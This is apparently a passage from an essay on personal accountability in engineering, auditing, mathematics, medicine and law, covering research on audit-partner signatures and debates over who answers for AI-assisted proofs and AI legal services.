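A licensing board can apply this strictly, as Missouri's did after two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had suggested replacing each long hanging rod with two shorter ones. That doubled the load on a connection, and nobody at the engineering firm calculated whether it would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and his superior, whose seal was on the drawings. The superior objected that he was being punished for someone else's work, but an appeal court rejected this argument in 1988 because the law made him responsible for what he had sealed.

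An AI system that proposes a cheaper joint puts an engineer in much the same position as that fabricator did. The ethics board of the American National Society of Professional Engineers has considered a hypothetical case in which an engineer gave only a cursory review to AI-generated plans that omitted safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge, though it did not object to the software itself.

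Britain has no general equivalent of the American engineer's personal seal. Anyone there may call themselves an engineer, chartered status is voluntary for most work, and a client would usually sue the firm. Japan tightened its rules after an architect admitted in 2005 that he had falsified earthquake-safety calculations for dozens of buildings. Reviewers had approved his computer printouts. The government then created a special qualification for people who design or check the structure of large buildings. Japan and the United States therefore both require a qualified individual, but British practice suggests a rich country can put up most of its buildings without a personal seal.

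### Whether signing an audit changes the work

None of these cases shows that making professionals sign leads to better work, because none compares them with similar professionals who did not have to sign. Auditing does allow a comparison, because governments began requiring audit firms to reveal who led each audit, and researchers can compare audits from before and after those rules took effect. The leader, called the engagement partner, is a partner at the outside firm that a company hires to check its accounts.

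Outsiders can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the accounts. The most common sign is abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that neither its cash flow nor its circumstances explain. Large abnormal accruals can mean that managers manipulated the figures and the auditor let them.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied a British rule that made partners sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In the first year, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies just met an earnings target. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, which express reservations about the accounts, and audit fees rose. Comparisons with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe generally supported the conclusion that audit quality had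 improved.

An American rule followed in January 2017. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) first simply compared the years before and after the rule. The results were partly encouraging, with lower abnormal accruals and a lower predicted risk of misstatement. (Chan Li also worked on the British study.) But audits might have been improving anyway, so the researchers subtracted the change among companies that the rule did not affect. If a warning sign becomes 5% rarer where naming is new and 4% rarer elsewhere, they attribute only the remaining 1 percentage point to naming.

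They used two main comparison groups. One was large companies that already identified the partner at shareholder meetings and posted the recordings or transcripts online. The other was companies whose auditors had reported shortly before the rule began. After the subtraction, eight of nine measures of quality showed no significant effect. On the ninth, companies reflected bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose by about 4% compared with the companies that had named partners early, but not compared with the other group.

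A result that is not significant does not rule out a real effect. In Britain, the signature rule lowered abnormal accruals by 0.041 relative to the comparison companies. In the American comparison with early namers, the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, so even the largest fall in that range is less than half the British one.

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported that audit quality rose significantly in the first year that American audit firms had to name the partner in charge. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that study compared companies only with their own earlier years, which would explain why the two groups' findings differ.

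The British and American results may differ because the act of signing itself makes people careful. British partners sign their own names on the report, while American partners still sign the firm's name and are named on a separate form, which the firm can file up to 35 days after the report. American partners also already faced a strict regulator and a high risk of lawsuits, so one more source of pressure may have made little difference.

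Evidence from other countries fits neither explanation well. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change in audit quality when the Netherlands introduced personal signatures, compared with Britain, which did not yet have them. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* (Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois, 2024) examined three ways of identifying the partner in Canada, including printing the name in the report. Canadian auditors work under less regulatory pressure than American ones, so naming had more room to help. Only three of the 32 main results were significant, and all three were favourable. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results at the usual 5% threshold.

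The British improvement may therefore have had other causes. Bédard and colleagues point out that the financial crisis and other new company-law requirements arrived at about the same time. *The facade of accountability* (2025) reports that British companies manipulated their earnings more after the rule than before, compared with companies in four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier. But Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information*, found that British analysts had better information after the rule, partly because of better audits. Since the rule appears to help or harm depending on the comparison, its average effect is probably small.

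Being named can also make people defensive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that American auditors issued more warnings that a company might not survive when partners were named, and that more of these were false alarms. A partner who fears for her reputation has a reason to warn too often, although an unnecessary warning can frighten a company's lenders. A theoretical paper also called *What’s in a Name?* adds that colleagues may check each other's work less when only the named partner's reputation is at risk.

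This evidence makes it less likely that printing Dunn's name on letters will improve benefit payments. Naming audit partners changed little, even though they can order more checks or refuse to approve the accounts. Dunn might respond more, because partners were already answerable in other ways and he is not. In Britain, for example, the regulator can act against the partner as well as the firm. The Financial Reporting Council (2020) permanently banned one partner from signing audit reports. In the AssetCo case, it fined the audit firm Grant Thornton £2.3 million and barred the partner for three years, according to Sustainable Investor's *The ESG Interview*.

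The history of these rules also doesn't fit the theory that Americans look for an individual while people in China look to the group. China, like Australia, France and Germany, has had partners' names in audit reports for decades. The United States didn't begin disclosing the names until 2017, and then on a separate form, mainly because audit firms opposed the change. They feared lawsuits against partners and argued that an audit is a team's work.

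### Who answers for a proof

Researchers need no licence and few have to insure their work, so they are held accountable mainly by being named as authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires authors to have contributed to the work, helped to write or revise it, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. Since 2023 its recommendations have excluded AI systems from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Most publishers follow a similar position from the Committee on Publication Ethics, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026).

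In 2026, AI systems began to produce important proofs largely by themselves, which made it harder to hold mathematicians responsible for AI-assisted work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, states that credit and responsibility belong to humans, and that responsibility for correct arguments and complete citations remains "exclusively with the human authors".

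OpenAI signs papers as a company rather than naming individual authors, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). When a blogger named the OpenAI researchers who had prompted and checked a proof about distances between points, a colleague objected that the whole company had achieved it. Audit firms had made much the same argument against naming partners.

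OpenAI said of a set of ten results, "we take responsibility for their correctness", in a statement quoted in *Quick clarification on authorship*, a blog post that defends the declaration. The company argued that naming human authors on a proof its system had generated would misrepresent who did the work. One of the declaration's authors called this taking "all responsibility and no credit" and thought it a clever political move.

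OpenAI has a point about honesty, because a mathematician who signs a proof she did not find is claiming something false, unless readers understand a signature to mean only that she vouches for the proof. But a company's promise is less than the declaration asks for. If a reader finds a gap in the argument, OpenAI can publish a correction, but no particular person has to explain the gap or risks a reputation on the proof. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes many computer science journals, rules this out by requiring every author to be an identifiable human who takes full responsibility, and it does not accept collective authorship.

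One reader of the blog post suggested, as a compromise, that an AI system could be a co-author alongside a human who answers for everything. This would openly separate credit from responsibility. Another reader objected that whoever takes the credit for a publication's strengths should also take the blame for its faults, and that blaming software achieves nothing.

A computer can now check many proofs line by line, which reduces the need for a person to vouch for each step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and to credit earlier work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has focused on whether authors understand their work, and requires every 2027 submission to have a video in which an author explains it. The programme committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made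 it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but their submissions are public and carry their names.

The video requirement is one of the few professional rules that test whether a person can explain the work, instead of accepting a signature as proof. An author could still rehearse a script that AI had written, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. A short live interview would be harder to fake but would take far more of the reviewers' time.

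Colleagues can apply some pressure where there is no formal rule. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, describes checking whether each new preprint in two fields during one week in September disclosed the use of AI. De Bie also set out to write politely to authors about their duty to report their methods properly.

### Protecting the public or the profession

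Professions have a financial interest in rules that keep a member in charge, because those rules also keep the member paid. The World Medical Association insists on a licensed physician "rather than any user", which denies experienced nurses and pharmacists the final say, even where they could check the output just as well. The association used broader wording in a joint statement with dentists, nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists to the World Health Organization, saying that AI must support the relationship between the patient and the "health professional".

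The American legal profession's record is mixed. In 2023 DoNotPay planned to have AI feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, but dropped the plan after its founder said that state bars had threatened him with prosecution. The cancellation protected lawyers from a cheap competitor before anyone could find out whether it helped defendants. But the Federal Trade Commission later alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Its customers had therefore needed protection too, which came from a consumer regulator rather than the legal profession.

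Fees are another place to look for self-interest. Under Opinion 512, lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they actually spend, even when AI makes them much faster. This is fair to clients but gives these lawyers less reason to adopt tools that could make their services affordable. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* supports the opinion's safeguards but says it "misfires" on fees.

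Auditing is the clearest evidence that personal responsibility is not a trick to protect a profession's monopoly. Investors' groups wanted the rule requiring audit firms to name the responsible partners, and the firms fought it because it would expose those partners. A profession that campaigns to keep the final decision but resists answering for it deserves more suspicion than one that accepts both.

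England has tried letting AI do some legal work while keeping a person responsible for it. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Some of its letters cost only a few pounds. The system may not propose case law, because the risk that it will invent cases is high, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. At that price the solicitors cannot work through every letter from scratch, so a client's protection depends heavily on how well they test the system and check samples of its output.
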